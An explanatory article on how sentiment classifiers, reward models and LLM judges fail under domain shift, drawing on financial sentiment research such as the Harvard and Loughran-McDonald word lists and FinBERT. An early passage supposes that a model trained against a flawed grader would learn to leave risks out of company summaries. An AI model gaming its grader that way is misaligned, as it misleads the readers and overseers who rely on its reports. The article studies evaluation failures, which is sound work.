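# How Automated Judges and Reward Models Fail in Unfamiliar Domains: Lessons from Financial Sentiment Analysis

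## What automated judges, reward models and domain shift are

An automated judge is a program that gives a text a label, score or grade in place of a human reader. A sentiment tool, one of the simplest kinds, sorts text into positive, negative and neutral. *Large language models in finance* (Kirtac and Germano, 2025) illustrates how such a tool can misread the headline "Apple reports record revenue despite concerns over supply chain disruptions." A tool that counts good and bad words may find "concerns" and "disruptions" and label the headline negative, although the main news is record revenue.

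Anyone who sees the headline next to the label will notice the mistake, but people use these tools to avoid checking each headline themselves. A trading program that acts on the label may sell on good news. If a developer used the same tool to grade a language model's summaries of company news, accurate summaries would get lower grades for mentioning risks. A model trained to earn higher grades would then probably learn to leave the risks out. This last point is an inference from how such training works, since it makes high-scoring text more likely whatever the reason for the score.

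### Sentiment classifiers

Researchers, traders and investors use sentiment tools on company filings, earnings announcements, analyst reports and news. Bisharat and Hean (2026) point out in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* that nobody can observe sentiment directly. These users therefore need a program that turns text into a number. There are three generations of such programs: dictionaries of scored words, neural networks trained on financial text, and general-purpose large language models (LLMs) that a user asks for a label.

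VADER, a general-purpose dictionary tool, is an example of the first generation. People scored each word in its list from −4 to +4. The program adds up the scores of the words it finds, adjusts the sum by rules, such as strengthening it for exclamation marks, and rescales the result to between −1 and +1, according to *A Sentiment Analysis Approach to the Prediction of Market Volatility* (2020). VADER's makers built it for social media. *On Quantifying Sentiments of Financial News* (2023) notes that its list includes "LOL", "nah" and "meh". Few annual reports contain these words. Finance researchers also borrowed the Harvard word list, a general dictionary that came from psychology and sociology.

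A neural classifier such as FinBERT, a version of the language model BERT for financial text, takes the whole sentence into account. It condenses the sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and a final layer turns those into three raw scores, one each for positive, neutral and negative. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. In Kirtac and Germano's example, raw scores of 2.5, 1.2 and −0.5 become about 76%, 21% and 4%. The 76% is the model's confidence that "positive" is the right label, not a measure of how positive the news is.

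In finance, the right sentiment label depends on the investor's point of view. In *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013) built the Financial PhraseBank, now a standard test, from nearly 5,000 news sentences. They asked 16 people with a background in finance or business whether each sentence might raise, lower or not affect the company's share price. A cheerful sentence with no bearing on the price counts as neutral. A sentence that only states a profit is also neutral, but one that reports a rise in profit is positive. In *FinBERT*, Araci (2019) quotes a sentence reporting that a company's pre-tax loss shrank from 2.2 million euros to 0.3 million. The annotators labelled it positive but FinBERT labelled it negative, so training on financial text does not remove every error of this sort.

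### Reward models

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer, usually after learning from people's preferences. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training chat assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

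Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 7 and 5 give the same probability as scores of 2 and 0. A score of 7 alone therefore does not indicate whether an answer is good.

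Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Training then minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs. This penalty is about 0.1 when the model gives a 90% probability that people prefer the answer they chose, and about 2.3 when it gives 10%, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. The formula has no term for truth or subject matter. The reward model learns whatever separated chosen from rejected answers in its training pairs, and those features may not mark a good answer outside the range of those pairs.

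Reward models can also help choose answers without further training of the language model. In best-of-N sampling, a program generates several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. In a company valuation, it could flag a wrong growth rate in the second line, whereas a model that scores only the whole answer would return a single number.

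### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade other models' answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes its inputs as the material to grade, a criterion such as accuracy or fluency, and sometimes a trusted reference answer for comparison. The judge may grade one answer, choose between two or rank a list. It returns a score, label or ranking, often with an explanation. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The prompt tells the judge to compare two answers briefly, then give a verdict of A, B or tie, and to disregard the answers' order and length.

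Developers use LLM judges to evaluate models, to supply rewards or feedback during training, and to label or generate data. Judges are also easy to move to a new domain. For example, a developer can switch a judge from travel advice to tax advice by rewriting a few lines of the prompt, and get fluent verdicts within minutes without testing whether the verdicts are accurate.

Chehbouni and colleagues borrow the distinction between reliability and validity from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects what it is supposed to measure. A word list is perfectly reliable because it always gives the same headline the same score, so running it again will never expose a misclassified word. Lambert mentions a common technique for LLM judges, setting the sampling temperature (the randomness of the model's output) to zero. This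 makes the verdicts more consistent but does not remove systematic errors.

### Three ways a domain can shift

Domain shift is a difference between the texts a tool was built or validated on, its source domain, and the texts it is now used on, its target domain. Sentiment classifiers, reward models and LLM judges are all exposed to it, because each turns text into a label or number and has been checked on only some kinds of text. This similarity is the reason to expect sentiment analysis to teach us something about judges, but that is still an inference. An LLM judge takes context into account, which a word list cannot do, so it may not make the same mistakes.

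In covariate shift, only the inputs change. Suppose a bank tests a classifier on news headlines and then runs it on earnings call transcripts. The transcripts have longer sentences, full of hedges that were rare in the headlines, but a sentence that could appear in either source has the same correct label in both.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines prior-probability shift as a change in the proportions of the labels while the examples within each label look the same as before. In the PhraseBank, 59.4% of sentences are neutral, 28.2% positive and 12.5% negative. Suppose a tool catches 80% of negative sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. At the PhraseBank's proportions, about 53% of its "negative" flags are correct. If a recession raised the share of negative sentences to 40%, about 84% would be correct, even though neither the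 tool nor the language within each label had changed.

Concept shift occurs when the same text deserves a different label. Park, Lee and Cho (2021), in *Automatic Construction of Context-Aware Sentiment Lexicon in the Financial Domain*, give the example of "liability", which sounds bad in ordinary English but is neutral in accounting. "Bear" and "bull" carry no particular sentiment in everyday use but a strong one in markets. The correct label can also change over time. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) cites sudden changes in the economy or in loan policy, after which an application that once indicated a safe borrower may indicate a risky one.

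For a text X and its correct label Y, the three kinds come down to which probability moves:

- Covariate shift changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X), the chance of each label given the text, alone.
- Prior-probability shift changes P(Y) and leaves P(X|Y) alone.
- Concept shift changes P(Y|X) itself.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learning system, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between text and label. Covariate shift is visible in the texts, for example as unfamiliar words, but concept shift can occur while the texts look exactly as before, and then only new labels from people who know the target domain will reveal it. A move from everyday English to finance probably mixes all three kinds.

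A reward model takes both a question and an answer as input, and either can be unfamiliar. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes prompt shift (unfamiliar questions) from response shift (unfamiliar answers). A reward model trained on everyday chat would face prompt shift if users began asking about bond contracts, and response shift if the questions stayed ordinary but the answers were written as cash-flow tables.

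### Accuracy, calibration and agreement

Accuracy is the share of judgments that match trusted labels. For a reward model, LeVine and colleagues count a pair as correct when the answer people preferred gets the higher score. They define the model's confidence as the larger of the two probabilities it assigns to the pair, which is never below 50%.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In the standard example from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence gets 80 of them right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the departures from this ideal. One sorts the judgments into groups of similar confidence, often ten, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with weights for group size:

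ECE = sum over groups of (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

An expected calibration error (ECE) computed over several domains can hide poor calibration in the domain that matters. Suppose a judge is 90% confident on each of 100 financial answers and right on 70. The gap is 20 percentage points, and since every answer falls in the same confidence group, the ECE is also 20 points. If we add 100 everyday answers on which the judge is 60% confident and right on 60, that group has no gap, so the overall ECE drops to 10 points, even though the judge is as overconfident about finance as before.

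Ranking and confidence can fail separately. Suppose a reward model compares 100 pairs of answers, scoring the better answer 2.94 points higher in 95 pairs and the worse answer 2.94 points higher in the other five. A lead of 2.94 corresponds to 95% confidence, which matches the model's accuracy. If every lead shrinks to a fifth of its size in a new domain, the same answers win and accuracy stays at 95%, but confidence falls to about 64%. A judge can also be well calibrated but useless for ranking. This happens if it picks at random between two answers and reports 50% confidence every time, because over many pairs it will be right about half the time.

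Whether a wrong ranking or a wrong confidence scale does more harm depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking, so the shrunken leads would not affect which answer it picks. But a company that sends every judgment below 80% confidence to a human expert would end up sending all of them. An error in the confidence scale is easy to correct when trusted labels are available. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number chosen using those labels, and it leaves accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains. This kind of rescaling cannot correct a wrong ranking.

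Accuracy has a weakness of its own when one label is very common. A program that called every PhraseBank sentence neutral would be right 59.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, which is how the always-neutral program scores. Two raters who both use the labels in the PhraseBank's proportions would agree on about 45% of sentences by chance, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.55. If both called 90% of sentences neutral, 5% positive and 5% negative, chance agreement would be 81.5%, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.19. Raw agreement rates are therefore a poor way to compare domains with different label proportions.

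### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably check unaided, such as an investment analysis that draws on thousands of filings. Reward models and LLM judges are obvious candidates because they apply a limited number of human judgments to far more work than people could grade. Researchers also simulate the problem with weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. However, accuracy, ECE and kappa all require trusted labels, and people can provide few of them for this kind of work.

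## The Harvard word list applied to company annual reports

Finance researchers faced this shortage of trusted labels early. Companies listed in the United States file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a typical 10-K is about 20,000 words long. Nobody had graded tens of thousands of these reports for tone, so researchers counted negative words instead, often with the Harvard list. Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested that list on 10-Ks in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* and found that almost three-quarters of the "negative" words it picked out are not normally negative in finance.

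### Two lists of negative words

The Harvard list was attractive because it was public, so anyone could repeat a count, and because finance researchers had not written it, so they could not choose words to suit a hypothesis. In 2007 the finance researcher Paul Tetlock had already applied the Harvard categories to a daily market column in the *Wall Street Journal* and found that more pessimistic columns preceded lower returns the next day. Unlike a newspaper column, however, a 10-K is a legal disclosure that the company itself writes.

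Loughran and McDonald began with the 2,005 words in Harvard's negative category and added their inflected forms, so that "accident" also covered "accidents" and "accidental". The expanded list had 4,187 words. They chose the forms by hand because automatic rules make mistakes. "Odd" may be negative, for example, but "odds" means something else.

They then collected 121,217 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008 and kept 50,115 of them, from 8,341 companies. The largest cut removed about 45,000 filings from filers with no match in the stock-price database, many of them partnerships and trusts. They also dropped companies whose shares cost less than $3 and reports of 2,000 words or fewer. From each remaining report they deleted most tables and all exhibits. One standard exhibit, a certification by the chief executive, contains "untrue", "omit", "weaknesses" and "fraud" regardless of the company's condition.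 The final sample still had 2.5 billion words.

To build a finance list, Loughran and McDonald counted every word in the 10-Ks. They examined each word that occurred in at least 5% of the filings and considered how a company would most likely use it. The resulting negative list has 2,337 words, including inflections. About half of them (1,121) are also on the Harvard list. The additions include "restated", "litigation", "misstatement" and "felony". They left out words such as "increase" and "decrease" because a decrease can be good news, as with costs, or bad news, as with revenue.

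Loughran and McDonald considered using stock returns to choose the words but decided against it, because managers could easily avoid a short list of words known to hurt the share price. The finance list therefore rests on their own judgment of single words, whereas the Financial PhraseBank's annotators judged whole sentences.

### What the Harvard list counted

Words that were not on the finance list made up 73.8% of the Harvard list's negative word count in the 10-Ks. Six common words accounted for about 19% of the count: "tax" (4.8%), "costs" (4.6%), "capital" (3.6%), "liabilities" (2.7%), "board" (2.1%) and "vice" (1.5%). Companies have to report their taxes and costs in good years and bad. "Board" usually refers to the board of directors, and "vice" to a vice-president.

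In any large body of text, a few words occur very often and most occur rarely, a pattern known as Zipf's law. A couple of dozen misclassified words can therefore distort the counts from a list of thousands. In a later survey, *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance*, Loughran and McDonald (2016) recommend that researchers always report which words dominate their counts. If "vice" and "board" are among the most frequent "negative" words, a reader can tell that something is wrong without any labelled documents.

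We can express the mismatch as precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged words that belong in the category, and recall is the share of the category's words that the tool flags. In the average 10-K, words on the Harvard list make up 3.79% of the text and words on the finance list 1.39%. If 26.2% of the Harvard count is also on the finance list, the overlap is

3.79% × 0.262 ≈ 0.99% of the text.

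Against the finance list, the Harvard list then has a precision of about 26% and a recall of 0.99 ÷ 1.39, or about 71%. In a 20,000-word report, it would flag about 760 words, of which some 200 would be negative in finance and 560 would be false alarms. It would also miss about 80 words that are negative in finance.

These figures are approximate. The 73.8% pools all the words in the sample, so long reports count for more, while 3.79% and 1.39% are averages over reports. Using only pooled figures gives a slightly lower recall of about 68%. "Loss" makes up 3.77% of the Harvard count and 9.73% of the finance count, so the finance count is about 38.7% as large as the Harvard count, and the recall is 26.2 divided by 38.7. Both calculations also assume that the finance list is correct, which is only partly true.

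### Random noise and systematic error

A tool with 26% precision may still be useful, depending on whether its errors are random. Suppose the number of times a company writes "tax" has nothing to do with its prospects. The word then adds random noise to the measure of tone. Noise of this kind makes any relationship between tone and, say, stock returns look weaker than it is, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

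estimated effect ≈ true effect × Var(T) ÷ (Var(T) + Var(E)),

where Var(T) is the variance of true tone across reports and Var(E) is the variance of the error. The formula holds if the error is unrelated to both the tone and the outcome.

Loughran and McDonald found a correlation of 0.701 between the two lists' percentages. If the finance list measured tone perfectly and the Harvard list added only random noise, the fraction in the formula would be 0.701 squared, or about 0.49. A researcher using the Harvard list would then find about half the true effect. Collecting more reports would narrow the margin of error but would not bring the estimate closer to the true effect.

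Other errors vary by industry. "Mine" is the most common Harvard negative word in the reports of coal and precious-metals companies, and it made up over a quarter of the Harvard count in Coeur d'Alene Mines' 1999 report. "Cancer" ranks tenth in pharmaceutical companies' reports and "crude" seventh in oil companies'. Counts of these words partly measure which industry a company belongs to. If the gold price fell and mining shares fell with it, a researcher might conclude that gloomy reports predict losses, even if no mining company had written a gloomy report. The attenuation formula does not apply to such errors, because they are related to the outcome. They can exaggerate an effect, hide it or reverse its sign.

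The 2016 survey gives more examples. A program that does not exclude company names will rate Best Buy's reports as very positive. One that counts "may" as a sign of uncertainty and ignores capitalization will detect a strong seasonal pattern every May.

The correlations with stock returns suggest that the Harvard list's errors were not only random noise. The finance list's percentage correlated at −0.021 with returns around the filing date. Random noise alone would have given the Harvard list a correlation of about 0.701 × −0.021, or −0.015, but its actual correlation was −0.004. Industry words could explain the gap, although both numbers are so small that other explanations are possible.

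The distinction should also apply to LLM judges, though this is an inference from statistics, and Loughran and McDonald did not study judges. If a developer averages a judge's scores over many answers, independent errors largely cancel out. But if the judge consistently marks answers down for using a harmless technical term, averaging won't remove the error, because every affected score is too low.

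### The test against stock returns

Since there were no trusted labels for whole reports, Loughran and McDonald used investors' reactions as a substitute. For each filing, they took the company's stock return over the four days starting on the filing date and subtracted the market's return. They estimated how this difference varied with the share of negative words, holding constant the company's industry, size, recent performance and several other features.

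The table gives the results as t-statistics, an estimate divided by its standard error. The last two rows use z-statistics, which have the same interpretation. By convention, a value above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Harvard, simple share | Finance, simple share | Harvard, reweighted | Finance, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-day return | −1.35 | −2.64 | −3.16 | −3.11 |
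| Four-day return, management discussion only | 0.35 | −0.68 | −1.96 | −1.96 |
| Trading volume around filing | 2.02 | 3.11 | 4.30 | 4.40 |
| Share-price volatility over the next year | 8.59 | 12.59 | 12.91 | 11.87 |
| Lawsuit alleging accounting fraud | 0.52 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.85 |
| Later admission of weak accounting controls | 1.43 | 3.95 | 4.45 | 5.10 |

Using each list's simple share of the text, only the finance list had a significant relationship with returns. The relationship was small, with a one-standard-deviation rise in finance-negative words associated with a return about 0.11 percentage points lower. The estimated coefficient for the Harvard list was 38% as large as the finance list's. The figure expected from random noise is 50%, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

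The picture changed when Loughran and McDonald gave common words less weight. They used a version of tf.idf, a standard formula from search engines. For a word that appears at least once in a report, the weight is

(1 + log(tf)) ÷ (1 + log(a)) × log(N ÷ df).

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the report, and a is the average word count in the report. N is the number of reports in the sample, and df is the number that contain the word. The first logarithm dampens repetition, so 100 mentions count about 5.6 times as much as one. The last factor reduces the weight of words that appear in nearly every report. It is about 0.01 for a word in 99% of reports and about 3, or 300 times as much, for a word in 5% of them.

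With these weights, the Harvard list did as well as the finance list (−3.16 against −3.11). The formula contains no information about finance. It helped because the Harvard list's biggest mistakes happened to be words like "tax" and "costs", which appear in the vast majority of 10-Ks and so lost nearly all their weight. The formula also reduced the weight of "loss", a correctly classified word that appears in more than 90% of the reports.

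Reweighting therefore helps with only one kind of mistake. "Mine" and "cancer" are probably rare outside a few industries, and the formula gives rare words more weight. It also limits how much repeated uses of "mine" add to a mining company's score, but the score still partly reflects the company's industry. Loughran and McDonald recommend reweighting but still advise researchers to use the finance list, because the Harvard list may pick up industry effects.

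Their 2016 survey also warns that there are many formulas for weighting words, and a researcher who tries several can settle on the one that gives the desired result. Jegadeesh and Wu (2013) conclude in *Word power* that choosing suitable weights is at least as important as having a complete and accurate word list.

### How much the finance list explains

Neither list explains much about returns. In all four regressions on the full reports, negative words, industry and all the other features together accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in returns (the R²). When Loughran and McDonald shortened the return window to three days, only the reweighted measures stayed significant, and with two days none did.

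The signal was no clearer in the management discussion, the section where executives explain the year's results in their own words. The simple shares gave no significant result there for either list, and the reweighted measures were borderline. This test covered fewer reports because many companies, especially large ones in the early years, put the discussion in a separate document.

Loughran and McDonald's *Internet Appendix for "When is a Liability not a Liability?"* (2011) reports two further checks. The first compared each report with the previous year's average for its industry. The finance list remained significant (−2.16) and the Harvard list did not (−1.16). The second was a trading strategy that each June bought stock in the companies with the fewest negative words and bet against those with the most. It earned between 0.08% and 0.24% a month after adjustment for common risk factors,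 and none of these returns differed significantly from zero. The highest came from the Harvard list with simple proportions of negative words.

The main evidence against the Harvard list is therefore how annual reports use its words. A reader can check that "vice" in a 10-K usually means a vice-president. Stock returns are noisier evidence, and the Harvard list did well on some outcomes, such as volatility over the following year, even without reweighting.

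The Harvard list's disadvantage also varied with the kind of document. In a sample of news stories from 1979 to 2007, its correlation with same-day returns was −0.039, close to the finance list's −0.044. The gap was wider in the prospectuses for 3,623 sales of new shares by listed companies. A better measure of tone should correlate more strongly with the discount at which the company sold the shares, and the correlation was 0.042 for the Harvard list and 0.064 for the finance list. Loughran and McDonald call this evidence preliminary. It fits the idea that a general tool falls further behind a specialized one as the text becomes less like ordinary prose, and it explains how the Harvard list could have earned a good reputation on newspapers.

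Even a correctly classified word may not predict the same thing in a new domain. Tetlock and two colleagues had found that more negative words in news stories preceded disappointing earnings. Loughran and McDonald found the opposite in the 10-Ks. With both lists, companies that used more negative words went on to beat analysts' forecasts by more. They suggest that managers may use gloomy language to lower expectations, which journalists have no reason to do.

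### The Diction software

Accounting researchers often used another general tool, a commercial program called Diction. They pooled its categories for praise, satisfaction and inspiration into 686 optimistic words, and its categories for blame, hardship and denial into 920 pessimistic ones. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, Loughran and McDonald (2015) examined a large sample of 10-Ks and judged that about 83% of the optimistic words and 70% of the pessimistic words appearing there were likely misclassified. The optimistic list includes "respect", "security", "power" and "authority". "Not" and "no" made up over 45% of the pessimistic count.

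*The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2015) describes a sample of 77,158 annual reports from 1994 to 2012. Diction's percentage of optimistic words had a slight negative correlation with the finance list's percentage of positive words. The two negative percentages were highly correlated, even though "not" and "no" made up nearly half of Diction's negative count. A high correlation with a better measure is therefore weak evidence that a tool has classified the right words.

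Studies using Diction had nevertheless produced significant findings. In one study described in the 2016 survey, a one-standard-deviation rise in the optimism of earnings announcements was associated with a 52% higher likelihood of a shareholder lawsuit. Loughran and McDonald concede in the survey that different dictionaries often lead to very similar results. Significant results don't show whether enough words were classified correctly to preserve the signal or the misclassified words were correlated with something else that predicts lawsuits.

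### Word lists learned from stock prices

Both the Harvard list and the finance list rely on human judgments of what words mean. Jegadeesh and Wu instead estimated a weight for each word from the stock returns that followed 10-K filings. To score a report, they multiplied each word's weight by the number of times the word appeared, added the results, and divided by the report's length. Their sample had 45,860 filings from 1995 to 2010, according to CFA Institute's *Word Power* (2014), a summary for investment professionals. They left out banks and other financial companies because words such as "risk" may not signal bad news in those companies' reports. A word list made for finance can therefore be subject to concept shift within finance.

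When Jegadeesh and Wu removed half of the words at random, the results did not change significantly. In the slides for their study, *Word Power*, they explain that errors in individual weights average out when many words contribute to a score. They also found that scores with price-based weights correlated weakly with tf.idf scores, even though both used the same words. Two researchers could therefore use the same word list and still rank the same reports quite differently.

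Ke, Kelly and Xiu (2019), in *Predicting Returns with Text Data*, did without a starting list. They worked with articles from Dow Jones Newswires, each about a single company, in three steps:

1. For each word, they calculated how often the share price rose when the word appeared in an article, and kept the words with the most lopsided records.
2. They estimated how frequently each of these words occurs in purely positive and purely negative articles.
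3. They gave each new article the score that best fits its mix of words, with a pull towards neutral so that a few words could not produce an extreme score.

Eleven words appeared on the positive list in at least ten of the 14 training periods. Only one of them, "surpass", is on Loughran and McDonald's positive list. Nine words were negative in every period, and four of these ("tumble", "blame", "auditor" and "plunge") are missing from Loughran and McDonald's negative list. A person listing positive words would be unlikely to think of some of the positive ones, such as "customary" and "discretion". These presumably come from standard phrases in announcements that investors welcome.

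García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, applied a similar idea to earnings calls, in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions. They trained an algorithm on calls from 2006 to 2015 and tested it on calls from 2016 to 2020. To filter out coincidences, they ran it on 500 random subsets of the training calls and kept only the words that were consistently positive or negative. When trained on the whole period, the method yields 75 positive and 94 negative words, and 48 of these are also on the finance lists.

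In the test period, features such as company size and the earnings surprise explained 1.7% of the variation in returns. Adding the words that only the algorithm chose raised this to 4.6%, while adding the words that appeared only in the finance lists raised it to 2.1%. This comparison understates the value of the finance lists, because García and colleagues had set aside the words that both methods chose. Adding those shared words raised the figure the most, to 5.4%, so human judgment and market reactions seem most reliable where they agree.

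García and colleagues then applied the lists to 10-Ks from 1996 to 2018, the kind of document for which Loughran and McDonald had built theirs. The finance lists' own words had almost no relationship with returns. The negative words were marginally significant (−1.9), and the positive words had the wrong sign. When they used the original years, they reproduced the 2011 results almost exactly. They suggest that investors now react less to 10-Ks because earnings calls, which usually come first, have become more prominent. If so, the lists may measure tone as well as they ever did, but the returns once used to validate them now respond less to 10-Ks.

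Azimi and Agrawal (2021), in *Is Positive Sentiment in Corporate Annual Reports Informative?*, object to deriving word weights from stock returns at all. Researchers often want to know whether a report's tone affects the share price, and a method that defines tone by its link with the price assumes that it does. Testing on later data, as García and colleagues did, guards against coincidences but does not answer this objection, because a word like "customary" may predict returns well without expressing any tone.

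By inference, the same objection applies to reward models, with people's choices between answers in place of stock prices. Even if a reward model predicts those choices accurately, that isn't evidence that people prefer the better answers.

### Words out of context

The finance list has continued to change since it was published. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) records the year each sentiment word was added to or removed from a list, and its general vocabulary now includes words from earnings calls. Users also adapt the list. The 2016 survey describes researchers who removed "question" from the negative words before studying earnings calls, because analysts on those calls ask questions whether the news is good or bad. They also stopped counting "good" as positive in "good morning".

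Some problems remain no matter how many such repairs are made. *How Much of a 10-K Matters?* (2026) finds that the finance list still leans negative on 10-Ks, partly because regulators require companies to describe their risks and companies do so in cautious language. In *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026), dictionary methods also gave too much weight to "loss" or "litigation" in articles that negated the bad news, while the language model LLaMA-3 gave more weight to the negation.

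Loughran and McDonald checked for negation only with positive words, by looking for "not", "no" and similar words among the three preceding words. They reasoned that companies often write "did not benefit" but rarely "not downgraded". This rule catches only the simplest cases. Azimi and Agrawal cite a 10-K sentence that conveys bad news using several positive words and no "not". It warns that competitors may achieve greater acceptance and so limit the company's ability to gain market share and customer loyalty.

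To see how often this matters, Azimi and Agrawal labelled 8,000 sentences from 10-Ks by hand. They also classified each sentence by whether it had more positive or more negative words from the finance lists, and this matched the hand label only 45% of the time. This is a severe test, because Loughran and McDonald designed the lists for whole reports, where some of these errors may cancel out. Azimi and Agrawal also used the labelled sentences to train a neural network that processes words in order, and it was 90% accurate on 1,500 sentences it had not seen.

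## General and finance-trained language models on financial sentences

A word list can get a sentence wrong because it misclassifies a word or doesn't account for how the words combine. Loughran and McDonald's finance list addresses only the first problem. Language models that process whole sentences should be able to address both, and they do far better than any word list on the Financial PhraseBank. Many of their remaining errors are on sentences that the human annotators also disagreed about.

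### Five sentences about losses, costs and profits

Malo and colleagues noticed that many financial terms have no sentiment until the quantity they name rises or falls. They marked operating profit as "positive-if-up" and liabilities as "negative-if-up", and combined these terms with a list of direction words such as "increase" and "plummet". Park and colleagues automated this by using labelled sentences to learn which nouns go with which direction. Their program counts a sentence's positive words from the finance list and subtracts the number of negative ones. It then adds a point if good pairs, such as "profit" with "up", outnumber bad ones, and subtracts one if there are more bad pairs. It labels the sentence positive if the total is above zero and negative if it is below.

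The last two columns of this table apply their rules and published word pairs to five sentences, shortened here.

| Sentence | Correct label | Finance list | List plus direction pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax loss was €0.3 million, compared with €2.2 million earlier | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Operating loss increased to €17 million from a loss of €10.8 million | Negative | Negative | Negative |
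| Unit costs for flight operations fell by 6.4 percent | Positive | Neutral | Neutral |
| Profit was €10.9 million, down from €14.3 million | Negative | Neutral | Negative |
| Profit was €0.3 million | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

In their original wording, the first two sentences both contain "loss" twice and no other word on the finance list. They get the same score, although one company's losses shrank and the other's grew, so the list is right about the second sentence only by luck. The list has no entry for "profit", "costs" or "fell", so it scores the other three sentences as neutral. The Harvard list would do worse on the sentence about flight costs, because it counts "costs" as negative.

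The direction pairs correct the fourth sentence but not the third. "Costs" with "fell" is a good pair, but the program also learned that "percent" with "fell" is a bad one, and the two cancel out. It lists "beer" and "Finnair" among the things that are good when they rise, and "traffic" among those that are bad. Park and colleagues had 675 training sentences in which up was good and only 27 in which up was bad, so the program had little evidence about costs.

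The first sentence is the one FinBERT also got wrong. Araci, in *FinBERT*, calls this the model's most common type of failure. The sentence has no direction word, such as "increased", so the model has to compare 0.3 with 2.2 and treat the smaller loss as good news. It did this in many similar sentences, but not reliably.

### VADER and the finance list on the PhraseBank

Park and colleagues also tested VADER, a general-purpose tool built for social media. VADER correctly labelled 57% of the 2,259 sentences on which all annotators agreed, the finance list 65%, and the list with direction pairs 81%. The comparison somewhat favours the direction pairs, because the program had learned them from other PhraseBank sentences. Since 61% of these sentences are neutral, a program that labels everything neutral would do better than VADER and only slightly worse than the finance list.

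VADER labelled nearly half of the sentences positive, although only a quarter were. Of its positive labels, 39% were correct, and it correctly labelled 23% of the negative sentences. The finance list made the opposite mistake. It labelled most sentences neutral because they contained none of its words, and it correctly labelled 16% of the positive ones. Bisharat and Hean obtained nearly the same accuracies in 2026, 57% for VADER and 64% for the finance list. VADER was 51% accurate on South African financial headlines, according to *Towards Financial Sentiment Analysis in a South African Landscape* (2021).

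### How the annotators labelled the PhraseBank

Malo and colleagues took the PhraseBank's sentences from English-language news about companies listed in Helsinki. They first discarded every sentence that contained no entry from their lexicon of more than 10,000, so every sentence in the dataset has at least some of the expected vocabulary.

The annotators were three researchers and 13 master's students at Aalto University School of Business, most of them in finance, accounting or economics. Their instructions were to judge each sentence in isolation and not to use anything they knew about the company. Between five and eight people labelled each sentence. (Bisharat and Hean write that all 16 labelled every sentence, but they did so only for a trial set of 150.)

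In the trial set, two annotators gave the same label 74.9% of the time on average, a kappa of about 0.55. Agreement was 98.7% when the choice was between positive and negative, and 94.2% between negative and neutral, but only 75.2% between positive and neutral. Malo and colleagues attribute this lower agreement to "company glitter", the upbeat language companies use about themselves. In one of their examples, a partnership gives a shipping company "the opportunity to update its fleet and improve its efficiency". A reader could label this positive because it suggests better prospects, or neutral because it is a standard phrase.

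The majority vote became the official label, and Malo and colleagues published four overlapping versions of the dataset:

- 4,840 sentences with more than 50% agreement
- 4,211 with more than 66%
- 3,448 with more than 75%
- 2,259 with full agreement

A score on the last version covers less than half of the sentences, and these are the easier ones.

FinBERT's errors follow the same pattern as the annotators' disagreements. It confused positive with neutral in 73% of its mistakes, and positive with negative in only 5%. Malo and colleagues examined 300 errors made by their earlier program, which combined direction rules with machine learning. In 43% of them, the sentence needed more context, and in 27% the program failed to detect how significant an event was for the company. Only 6% involved an expression missing from the lexicon, so a better vocabulary would have fixed few of these errors.

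### Two models called FinBERT

BERT learned general English by predicting hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia. This stage, called pretraining, needs no sentiment labels. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples.

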